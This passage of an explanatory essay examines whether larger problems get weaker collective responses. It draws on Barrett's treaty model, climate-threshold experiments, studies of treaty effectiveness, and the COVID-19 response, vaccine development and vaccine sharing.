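More research doesn't necessarily give a society more variety in Ashby's sense, either. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* that AI increases the impact of individual scientists but narrows the range of topics scientists collectively study. If a new threat falls in a neglected area, fewer ideas may be ready to use against it.

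The bottleneck may disappear where computers can do the checking. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of theoretical computer science, where researchers can write results in a formal language such as Lean and have a program verify them. This fits the finding by Hu and colleagues that groups do best on tasks where people can recognise a right answer. Medicine is harder to speed up. AI can shorten recruitment for a clinical trial by searching health records for suitable patients, but testing whether a vaccine still protects people after a year still takes a year.

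## Do agreements between states weaken as more states are needed?

Nobody can force a state to join a treaty, so treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) works out how many countries can belong to such a treaty.

### Barrett's model

Suppose that acting costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone loses 2.5, so without a treaty no country acts. If *z* countries act, each of them gets *z* − 3.5, and each country that doesn't act gets *z*.

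Countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together whether to act, and they all keep their word. If three countries sign, each would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from acting together, so they won't act. If four sign, each would get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so they will.

A treaty with four members is stable. If one left, the other three would stop acting, and the country that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. A fifth country would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, but it gets 4 by staying out. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit.

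The number of countries in the world doesn't affect this calculation, so four countries sign whether there are 10 or 100. With 10 countries, full cooperation would be worth 65 in total and the treaty achieves 26, or 40% of the possible gain. With 100, full cooperation would be worth 9,650 and the treaty achieves 386, or 4%. Having more countries doesn't reduce the effort, but the response gap grows because far more countries should be acting and aren't.

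The model's prediction about stakes is worse. The table keeps the cost at 3.5 and the number of countries at 100, and changes only the benefit:

| Benefit to each country from each action | Countries that act | Possible total gain | Share of it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 98 | 10 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 18 | 1,650 | 18% |
| 1 | 4 | 9,650 | 4% |
| 2 | 2 | 19,650 | 2% |
| 4 | 100 | 39,650 | 100% |

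When the benefit is small, nearly every country joins the treaty, but it achieves very little. As the benefit rises, a smaller group finds it worthwhile to act without the rest, so each of the others can safely stay out. When the benefit rises tenfold, from 0.2 to 2, the number of countries acting falls from 18 to 2, a response elasticity of about −0.95. This is the strong form of the scale thesis, in which larger problems get less total effort. It does not hold in the last row, where the benefit exceeds the cost and every country acts without a treaty.

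### What the result depends on

Real treaties are much larger than four countries. According to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, the average environmental agreement has 25 countries, and more than three quarters of agreements have more than five. This may be because many agreements require little, as in the table's first row, or because the model omits something important.

This example leaves out a lot by assuming that countries are identical, that each either acts or doesn't, and that every action costs the same and does the same good. In *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, Karp and Simon (2012) point out that the consensus on small coalitions came from particular examples like this one. They show that under other assumptions about costs, a stable treaty can be large even when there is much to gain.

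The result also depends on the assumption that members always do what is best for them at the time. All 100 countries could agree to stop acting if any one of them left, and if everyone believed this, nobody would leave. But each of the 99 remaining members would lose 95.5 by carrying out the threat, so they would rather continue without the country that left. A country considering leaving knows this, so the threat would not deter it.

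Repeated play lets countries punish a defection later, but in Barrett's analysis this doesn't raise the limit on how many can cooperate. Patient countries can keep up cooperation in any number if they all threaten to stop forever after a single defection, but Barrett objects that after a defection they would all prefer to renegotiate and start again. He therefore considers a milder punishment, in which the defector acts alone for one period while the others do nothing, and then everyone resumes. Each punisher gets 1 in that period, but would get *N* − 3.5 by forgiving the defector at once, where *N* is the number of countries. Punishing is therefore better only if *N* is four or fewer. Larger treaties can survive in some later models, in which a breakdown means a long and costly delay before countries can reach a new agreement.

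Trade measures are more promising. In the example, a country saves 2.5 by staying out, however many others are in. If members refuse to trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses more than 2.5 as a result, every country will want to join once enough others have. The penalty needed is the same for 10 countries as for 100. Getting started is difficult because losing trade with three small countries does little harm. Members also lose trade, so outsiders may not believe they will carry out the threat.

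*Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* presents a model in which ordinary trade can also make a stable treaty larger, but the larger treaties don't cut emissions much more.

The four members could gain by paying an outsider to act, since acting loses the outsider 2.5 but is worth 4 in total to the members. But if one member left, each action would still be worth 3 to the other three, more than the 2.5 needed, so they could keep paying while the country that left benefited for free. Side payments therefore work better if members can bind themselves to stay, or if some countries care far more about the problem than others and will pay regardless.

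### Best shots and weakest links

Barrett models an aggregate-effort problem, in which every contribution adds the same amount. Adding countries has quite different effects on best-shot and weakest-link problems.

In a best-shot problem, each additional country that tries raises the chance of success. Suppose each country has a 2% chance of discovering a vaccine, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18% if 10 countries try and 87% if 100 do. Countries might leave the work to others, but as in the volunteer's dilemma, this becomes less likely when a success is worth far more than it costs.

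In a weakest-link problem, every extra country adds another chance of failure. If each country has a 2% chance of failing to contain a virus, the chance that all of them succeed is 82% with 10 countries and 13% with 100. But as with smallpox, no country gains by holding back while the others do their part, so the danger comes from countries that are too poor, too disorganised or too distrustful to do theirs. Richer countries can reduce that danger by paying for the work, and it is in their own interest to do so.

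### Experiments with a catastrophe threshold

If emissions above a certain level would trigger a catastrophe, countries together have to cut emissions by a certain total, and falling just short may be almost as bad as doing nothing. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues simulated this problem with 30 groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the group put in less than €120, everyone risked losing whatever they had left. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none of ten when it was 10%.

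Higher stakes clearly helped, but the result at 50% is less of a failure than it looks. A student who gave a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody in the group gave anything, each student had a 50% chance of keeping €40, which is also worth €20 on average.

Milinski's groups were all the same size. *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports on a similar game with 720 Chinese students in groups of two, five and ten. Each student had 20 units, and a group had to give an average of 10 per person. Without punishment, students gave an average of 7.6 units in pairs, 4.8 in groups of five and 4.0 in groups of ten, and larger groups failed more often. Jiang and colleagues think this supports Olson's argument about large groups.

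It is weak support, because the risk of loss was again 50%, so full success was worth no more on average than giving nothing. There were also only 16 groups of ten, divided between several versions of the game. In some versions, students who gave nothing in a round risked a fine of 3 units. When the fine was certain, every group of ten succeeded. This is unsurprising, since giving one unit cost less than the fine, but it shows that a large group can succeed when free riding is unprofitable.

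Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, give a theoretical reason why size might matter. In their model, people tend to copy whatever strategy earns more. A group succeeds if at least *M* of its *N* members contribute, and if it fails, everyone loses everything with probability *r*. A contribution makes a difference only if exactly *M* − 1 of the others contribute. If *x* is the share of people who contribute and *c* is the cost as a share of a person's wealth, contributing pays when

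$$r \binom{N-1}{M-1} x^{M-1}(1-x)^{N-M} > c$$

The part after *r* is the chance of being decisive. If half the members have to contribute, this chance is at most 35% in a group of six and about 10% in a group of 60. Contributing 20% of one's wealth can therefore be worthwhile in the group of six when the risk is above 58%, but never in the group of 60.

Santos and Pacheco conclude that small groups, high risk and demanding targets all make success more likely. Demanding targets help because when everyone has to contribute, each person is decisive as long as the others do their part. But their model leaves out negotiation. If 60 countries agree on exactly which 30 will act, each of the 30 knows it is decisive, even though the group is large.

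### What if nobody knows where the threshold is?

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that negotiation worked very well, but only when people knew how much their group had to contribute. They put 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to everyone in the group, but if the group contributed too few, everyone lost a larger sum. Before deciding, the students proposed a group target and said how much they intended to give.

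When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe. Ten of those 20 groups knew only that a catastrophe would lose them between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of 20 groups contributed enough to be sure of avoiding catastrophe. It was certain for 16 of them and at least 80% likely for the other four. On average, these groups proposed a higher target than the others, about 166 chips, but contributed fewer than 80.

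Uncertainty does this because it makes each contribution less decisive. Suppose the other nine have given enough for the group to reach the top of the range if the tenth does too. By giving one chip fewer, the tenth person saves €1 and loses €0.05 of benefit, a net saving of €0.95. If the range is 100 chips wide, this adds one percentage point to the risk of losing €15, which costs only €0.15 on average. In general, with a loss of *X*, holding back doesn't pay as long as

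$$\text{width of the range} \le \frac{X}{1 - 0.05} = \frac{15}{0.95} \approx 15.8$$

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ten groups for each range:

| Threshold (chips) | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
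| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The results in the first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups.

The formula includes the size of the loss but not the number of players. In this model, higher stakes help, because a loss of €95 would make even a range of 100 chips manageable. Extra players do no harm as long as they can all agree on their shares. The experiments are good evidence about uncertainty, but they can't confirm that adding players is harmless, because every group had ten members.

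A newer experiment shows that groups can miss a threshold even when they know exactly where it is. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 people in groups of five, with 25 groups playing each version of the game. Every group reached a threshold of exactly 100 tokens, which was half of the group's money. Only 64% of groups reached a threshold of exactly 150 tokens, or three quarters of their money. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 tokens, only 28% of groups gave at least 150.

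Some groups began with a threshold range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was close to 150. To reach it, they had to give almost as much as the rules allowed in the remaining rounds. They gave much more than before, but only 28% to 36% of them reached 150.

### Do treaties work?

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues looked for every study that had measured a treaty's effects statistically. They found 224, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers.

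Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, with or without enforcement. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that, for these treaties, enforcement, such as fining or expelling members, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. Most global treaties, including the Pandemic Agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in 2025, have no such penalties.

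Treaties also seemed to achieve less when more countries negotiated them. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five countries did better. He and Hoffman suggest that large negotiations water treaties down because every country has to accept the text. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan they published in advance, included a comparison by number of countries. But they call the pattern only suggestive, and it may have little to do with size. Trade treaties often come from economic organisations and human rights treaties from the United Nations, so large and small negotiations deal with different subjects.

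The researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how strong the evidence is for an effect. A small effect in a large study can have a higher Z-statistic than a large effect in a small one, so the averages are a poor measure of how much a treaty achieved.

Countries also choose which treaties to join, which can distort estimates of a treaty's effect. A treaty can look effective because only countries that already meant to comply have signed it, or harmful because repressive governments signed it to improve their image. Signing for image may explain why the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Political scientists have argued for years about how serious this distortion is. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that it exists, but argues that a treaty can both attract willing countries and change their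 behaviour.

The effect of a treaty is also hard to measure when almost every country has joined, because there are hardly any outsiders left for comparison. This is true of the Montreal Protocol, which most people would name first as a successful global treaty. For such treaties, case histories may be more informative than the averages.

### Three near-universal efforts

Smallpox eradication, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the climate agreements all needed almost every country in the world. They had very different results:

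| | Smallpox eradication | Montreal Protocol | Climate agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of problem | Weakest link | Aggregate effort | Aggregate effort |
| Cost compared with benefit | Very low | Low | High for deep cuts |
| Technology | One-dose vaccine | Substitutes for most uses within a few years | Cheap for electricity, expensive for steel and flying |
| Penalty for staying out | None | Trade restrictions | None |
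| Result | Eradicated by 1980 | Almost complete phase-out | Record emissions in 2024 |

The World Health Organization began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from smallpox, mostly on vaccination, and could stop once the disease was gone. Rich countries therefore had a selfish reason to help poor ones, though the organisation still struggled to raise voluntary contributions. The virus had no animal host, and health workers could easily find cases by the rash and vaccinate the people around them.

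Polio shows how much these details matter. Eradicating it is also a weakest-link problem that involves every country, and governments have worked on it since 1988 with far more money. But most infected people have no symptoms, children need several doses of the vaccine, and fighting has kept health workers out of some areas. Wild polio was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

Countries agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Barrett argues that the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its cost that every industrial country would have banned CFCs even if no other did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that a ban would cost the United States $21 billion and, even if it acted alone, bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits,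 mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Rich countries therefore belong in the last row of the table on stakes, where nobody needs a treaty.

Poorer countries had less to gain, and CFC factories could have moved to any country that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol addressed both problems by banning members from trading CFCs with non-members and, from 1991, paying developing countries' extra costs through a fund. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riders. That is plausible, but the fund and the new substitutes arrived at around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

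The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, including every UN member state, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally controlled. According to a UN-backed assessment in 2022, the ozone layer should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Compliance hasn't been perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 countries agreed to amend the protocol to cut those too, and more than 160 have ratified the amendment.

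Delegates to the ozone talks proposed the Montreal Protocol as a model for the climate treaty negotiated in Kyoto in 1997. Barrett notes that the Kyoto Protocol copied several of the Montreal Protocol's features, but not its penalty for staying out. According to Harstad, 35 countries took on targets in Kyoto's first period that averaged a 5% cut in emissions from 1990 levels. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada left it.

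The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by letting each set its own target. This fits Barrett's prediction that a treaty can have very many members if it requires little of them. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would still warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries fully met their pledges, while the agreement's goal is to stay well below 2°C.

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and President Trump announced that month that it would also leave the 1992 convention on which the agreement is based. *The Trump Administration Steps Back from International Environmental Cooperation* (Knox, Bodansky and Rajamani, 2025) had already described how the administration was reducing its participation in such agreements. No other country withdrew from Paris in the year after the United States gave notice, although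 in Barrett's model one country's exit makes the other members stop acting. The other Paris members probably stayed because the agreement lets them do roughly what they would have done anyway.

The November 2025 climate talks in Belém, Brazil, ended without a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. IISD's review *State of Global Environmental Governance 2025* reports that countries were preparing to discuss fossil fuels at a conference outside the formal UN process, and that talks on a plastic pollution treaty had stalled.

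Cost seems to best explain why these three efforts turned out so differently. In both successes, most of the countries that could pay had good reason to do so for their own sake, because technology had made the price so low. The number of countries can't explain the difference, since all three efforts needed nearly every country, and enforcement can't fully explain it, since smallpox eradication succeeded without any. But there are only three cases, and the two successes had most of the advantages, so the cost explanation is plausible rather than proven.

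The European Union's carbon charge on imports of goods such as steel and cement may provide better evidence. It has applied since January 2026, with the first payments due in 2027. Unlike the Montreal restrictions, the charge depends on the emissions from making the goods, not on whether the exporting country belongs to a treaty. It could still give other countries a reason to price carbon themselves, because exporters can deduct what they have already paid at home.

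The price of solar panels also fell by about 90% in the 2010s, and batteries became much cheaper. In Barrett's model, as the cost of acting falls, the stable treaty coalition shrinks until the cost drops below the benefit to a single country, and then every country acts. Many countries have reached that point for new electricity, where solar power is often the cheapest option, so even a government that cares nothing about the climate has a reason to choose it. Steel, aviation and farming are still far from that point.

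## Was the response to COVID-19 worse because the problem was so large?

COVID-19 killed more people in two years than any epidemic since the influenza pandemic of 1918, and official inquiries have judged the response harshly. These facts fit the scale thesis, but the pandemic became so large partly because the early response was poor, so its size can't fully explain that response.

### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

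Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which comes from a relative of the COVID-19 virus, spread from southern China to more than 20 other countries in 2002–03. Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014–16. The table compares them with COVID-19:

| | SARS | Ebola | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known cases | November 2002 | December 2013 | December 2019 |
| WHO's first public report | 11 February 2003 (305 cases) | 23 March 2014 (49 cases) | 5 January 2020 (44 cases) |
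| WHO's global alert or emergency declaration | 12 March 2003 | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
| Spread before symptoms | Rare | Rare | Common |
| Recorded deaths | 774 | About 11,300 | Over 7 million |
| Result | Contained in July 2003 | Contained in 2016 | Never contained |

The SARS, Ebola and COVID-19 outbreaks all looked small when WHO first reported them. COVID-19 looked the smallest, though doctors had certainly missed many mild cases. Judged by how soon WHO raised the alarm, COVID-19 got the quickest response even though it became the largest outbreak. The alarm came about two months after the first known cases, compared with four months for SARS and eight for Ebola.

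The results differed so much largely because the viruses spread differently. SARS patients were most infectious in about their second week of illness, when many were already in hospital, so isolating sick people stopped most of the spread. In an early study of COVID-19, an estimated 44% of infections came from people who had no symptoms yet. If each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, perfect isolation from the first symptoms would reduce that number to 2.5 × 0.44 = 1.1, and the outbreak would still grow. Isolating sick people, the measure that did most to stop SARS, would therefore have failed against COVID-19 even if governments had carried it out perfectly.

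### How a delay makes an outbreak larger

If infections double every *T* days, waiting *d* days before acting multiplies them by

$$2^{d/T}$$

A two-week delay therefore costs far more with a fast virus than with a slow one:

| Doubling time | Infections after a two-week delay |
|---|---|
| 3 days (COVID-19 in parts of Europe, early March 2020) | 25 times as many |
| 5 days | 7 times as many |
| 7 days | 4 times as many |
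| 24 days (Ebola in Liberia, summer 2014) | 1.5 times as many |

If infections fall at the same rate whenever the measures start, a delay multiplies total deaths in the wave by about as much as it multiplies infections. Two governments could carry out the same plan equally well, but if one started two weeks later, its outbreak could be 25 times as large. A historian comparing the two would find that the larger outbreak got the worse response, even though its size had no effect on anyone's thinking.

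In practice a delay usually does less harm than this, because frightened people start avoiding one another before the government tells them to. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry relied on modelling which estimated that locking down on 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the country did, would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by about 23,000, or 48%. On this estimate the week's delay roughly doubled the deaths, while a three-day doubling time would imply a fivefold increase. The statistician Simon Wood has argued from the timing of deaths that infections were probably falling before the lockdown began, in which case the model may overstate the lockdown's effect.

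### What the inquiries found

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed the international response at the request of WHO's members. It was led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The panel's *COVID-19* (2021) criticises governments for ignoring years of warnings and spending too little on preparation. Doctors in Wuhan spotted the unusual pneumonia quickly, in late December 2019, but the procedures for notifying WHO and declaring an emergency were too slow for a virus that spread so fast. Common Dreams (2021) reports that the panel thought WHO should have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020, about a week before it did. Too many countries then spent February waiting to see what would happen.

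The panel concluded that the pandemic had been preventable. As evidence, it cited the low death tolls in several countries that acted immediately after the declaration, according to Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021). This shows that a country could protect itself, but preventing a pandemic is much harder because it is a weakest-link problem, and the virus had already reached about 20 countries by the end of January.

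The UK Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, with an outdated plan designed for influenza. Its second, in November 2025, covered political decisions. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) notes that the second report called February 2020 "a lost month", in which the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired none of the government's emergency meetings and work slowed during the school half-term holiday. Fox's *UK's Covid response was 'too little, too late'* reports that all four UK nations acted too late despite clear signs that the virus was spreading globally. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* adds that the country might have avoided a lockdown altogether if voluntary measures, such as isolating people with symptoms and their households, had begun before 16 March.

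These failures don't fit Weick's mechanism well. He expected people to think less clearly when a problem alarmed them, but Hallett criticised ministers for failing to appreciate the danger (RNZ, 2025). At the end of February, the UK had confirmed only 23 cases. The government made its most damaging mistakes while the problem still looked small, and it might have done better if someone had made the problem sound larger.

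Stress may have mattered more from March onwards. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, Hallett acknowledges that decision-makers were under extreme pressure and often had no good option. The report also describes a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government, though it is hard to tell how much of that came from the crisis rather than from the people involved.

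Hallett's team knew how the pandemic had turned out, so outcome bias could have made its judgements harsher. But some of the evidence, such as who attended which meetings, doesn't depend on the outcome. The government also repeated its mistake. On 21 September 2020 its scientific advisers recommended a short lockdown, but England didn't lock down until 5 November. Outlook India's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* reports that the Inquiry called the failure to learn from the first wave "inexcusable".

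The autumn delay is better evidence for the scale thesis, since by then the government knew how large the problem was. But the same government, facing the same pandemic, set up a Vaccine Taskforce that ordered several promising vaccines early and helped the UK start vaccinating before any other Western country. The size of the problem can't explain why one set of decisions was so much better than the other.

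### Did better-prepared countries do better?

Countries also had very different results. *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, a study of 40 industrialised countries, compared deaths over the 52 weeks before mass vaccination with the number normally expected. It reports that deaths were 3–6% below normal in Iceland, Australia and New Zealand, and at least 20% above normal in the United States, Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

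Experts had tried to predict such differences. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and the UK second. Early studies found that the index predicted outcomes poorly. For example, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither this index nor WHO's assessment was correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died.

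The relationship between preparedness and COVID-19 deaths depended partly on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared preparedness scores with death rates in the larger European Union countries and the UK. Countries with higher scores had more deaths per person early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52) but fewer by July 2021 (−0.55).

Better-prepared countries also count more of their deaths and tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both in 183 countries. They estimated excess deaths (those above the normal number) in 2020 and 2021, then divided each country's total by the deaths it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the US rate for that age.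 Before the age adjustment, the correlation between preparedness and deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. Afterwards it was −0.39. After adjusting for national income, countries that scored 5 points higher on preparedness had ratios 0.21 lower on average, compared with a world average of 1.79.

One reason for caution is that some of the researchers had helped to develop the index. The result also depended on estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), and disappeared when the researchers used estimates from WHO or The Economist. And the strongest correlations were with factors that had little to do with public health. The correlation was −0.60 for government effectiveness but only −0.14 for laboratory quality.

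The index may therefore mostly measure whether a country is rich and well governed. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker within advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. But splitting such a small sample makes real effects harder to detect. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, report a clearer link in a larger sample, even after adjusting for income and corruption. In a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000.

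Boyd and colleagues found no such link among islands, which averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere. Islands could close their borders more easily. A related study of 193 countries, *Impact of Covid-19 Control Strategies on Health and GDP Growth Outcomes*, reports that countries that explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had about 2 fewer deaths than normal per 100,000, while the others had 167 more. Reverse causation may account for part of this gap too, because eliminating the virus was only realistic for countries that still had few cases.

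By contrast, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, found no meaningful link between 12 measures of preparedness and either infection rates or death rates among infected people. They estimated these rates for 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted for factors such as age, income, altitude and season. Trust had a much stronger link with infections. Differences in trust in government explained about 7% of the variation in infection rates between countries, and differences in trust in other people explained about 17%.

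If these links are causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40%. This is plausible because controlling a pandemic requires millions of people to cooperate, and staying at home does less good if the neighbours ignore the rules. But countries where people distrust one another also tend to have more inequality and corruption, which could be the real cause of their higher infection rates. The 40% estimate suggests that trust may matter a lot, but it isn't a forecast of what a campaign to build trust would achieve.

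### Did countries with more people do worse?

None of these studies was designed to test the scale thesis, but a few include population size. The most useful is a 2026 preprint, *Democracy's crisis advantage seems conditional*, which included population in its models of excess mortality. Across 163 countries, those with larger populations had slightly higher excess mortality when democracy, income and preparedness were held constant, but chance could easily explain the pattern (p = 0.18). There was no pattern among the 134 countries that weren't islands (p = 0.95), though the margin of error is wide enough that a country with ten times the population could still have had mortality about a fifth higher or lower.

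Kratochvíl and Havlíček (2024), in *The fallacy of global comparisons based on per capita measures*, found that larger countries reported slightly fewer deaths per person, with a correlation of −0.20. This probably reflects differences in record-keeping more than differences in the response. India, for example, reported about half a million deaths by the end of 2021, while WHO estimated 4.7 million excess deaths.

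There is no good evidence that larger countries handled the pandemic worse. But comparing countries by size is only a limited test of whether larger problems get worse responses, because a country with ten times the population also has about ten times as many nurses, officials and taxpayers, and the danger to each person was similar everywhere.

### Developing the vaccines

Vaccine development is the best evidence that a large problem can get a better response. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the British regulator authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

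Money made a large difference to vaccine development. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which supported six main candidates, two from each of three technologies. If each candidate had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Using three technologies made the chances more independent, because a flaw in one technology wouldn't affect the other two.

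The programme also took over much of the companies' financial risk. Firms normally wait for trial results before they build factories, since a failed vaccine would make them worthless. Warp Speed paid for manufacturing during the trials, so doses were ready as soon as regulators approved them. It also promised to buy successful vaccines. Pfizer took no development money but had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses if its vaccine won approval.

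The US government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. This was cheap compared with 1% of annual US output, which was worth more than $200 billion. As with Barrett's asteroid, the stakes were so high that one country had good reason to pay for a best-shot effort by itself.

Smaller outbreaks got a much smaller response than COVID-19. SARS disappeared before anyone could test a vaccine in a large trial, and funding then dried up. Researchers in Texas had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials by 2016 but couldn't find the money to run them. An Ebola vaccine that had protected monkeys in 2005 got little further until the 2014 epidemic, when researchers quickly organised a trial in Guinea that showed it worked.

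High stakes don't guarantee a vaccine, though. AIDS has killed more than 40 million people and still has no vaccine after four decades of research, because HIV mutates quickly and hides inside cells. COVID-19 was an easier target, and scientists had a head start from years of work on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses.

Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved vary widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated 19.8 million in 185 countries in the first year of vaccination alone. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020–2024*, put the worldwide total at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million.

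The estimates differ mainly because nobody can observe what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues simulated how the virus would have spread, assuming governments and the public would have taken no extra precautions. That probably makes their figure too high, since people tend to be more careful when more people around them are dying. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed the virus killed a smaller share of the people it infected, and they left out the protection vaccinated people gave others, which probably makes their figure too low. But even 1.4 million lives saved would justify the cost many times over.

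### Sharing the vaccines

Vaccine distribution went much worse. WHO and two international vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines for the whole world and share them fairly. It aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but didn't deliver its billionth until January 2022. By then about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten had in low-income countries.

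Rich countries signed contracts with vaccine manufacturers before COVAX had raised enough money to compete. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India restricted vaccine exports in early 2021 when its own infections surged. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021.

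COVAX still did a lot of good. Gavi estimates that it prevented 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries by the end of 2022. That is more than Ioannidis and colleagues attribute to all COVID-19 vaccines worldwide, so at least one of the estimates must be badly wrong.

Vaccine distribution went worse than vaccine development even though the stakes were just as high, so the size of the problem can't explain the difference. Distribution went worse because doses, unlike the knowledge of how to make a vaccine, are not a public good. Everyone can benefit from the same discovery, but a dose that goes to a healthy 30-year-old in Canada can't go to a nurse in Malawi. The high stakes made governments willing to pay for research, but also made them compete for doses.

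### The Pandemic Agreement

In their 2024 follow-up, The Independent Panel's *No time to gamble*, Clark and Johnson Sirleaf recalled that they had wanted COVID-19 to be the last pandemic of such devastation, but wrote, "At the current rate of change, it will not be."

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement a year later, in May 2025. Its central bargain is meant to prevent another competition for doses. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of it free. But the members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

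WHO member states missed their first deadline, in May 2026. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reports that they asked for up to another year. Another round in July ended without consensus. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want companies and researchers to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that nobody could then tell which companies had used the data and owed something in return.

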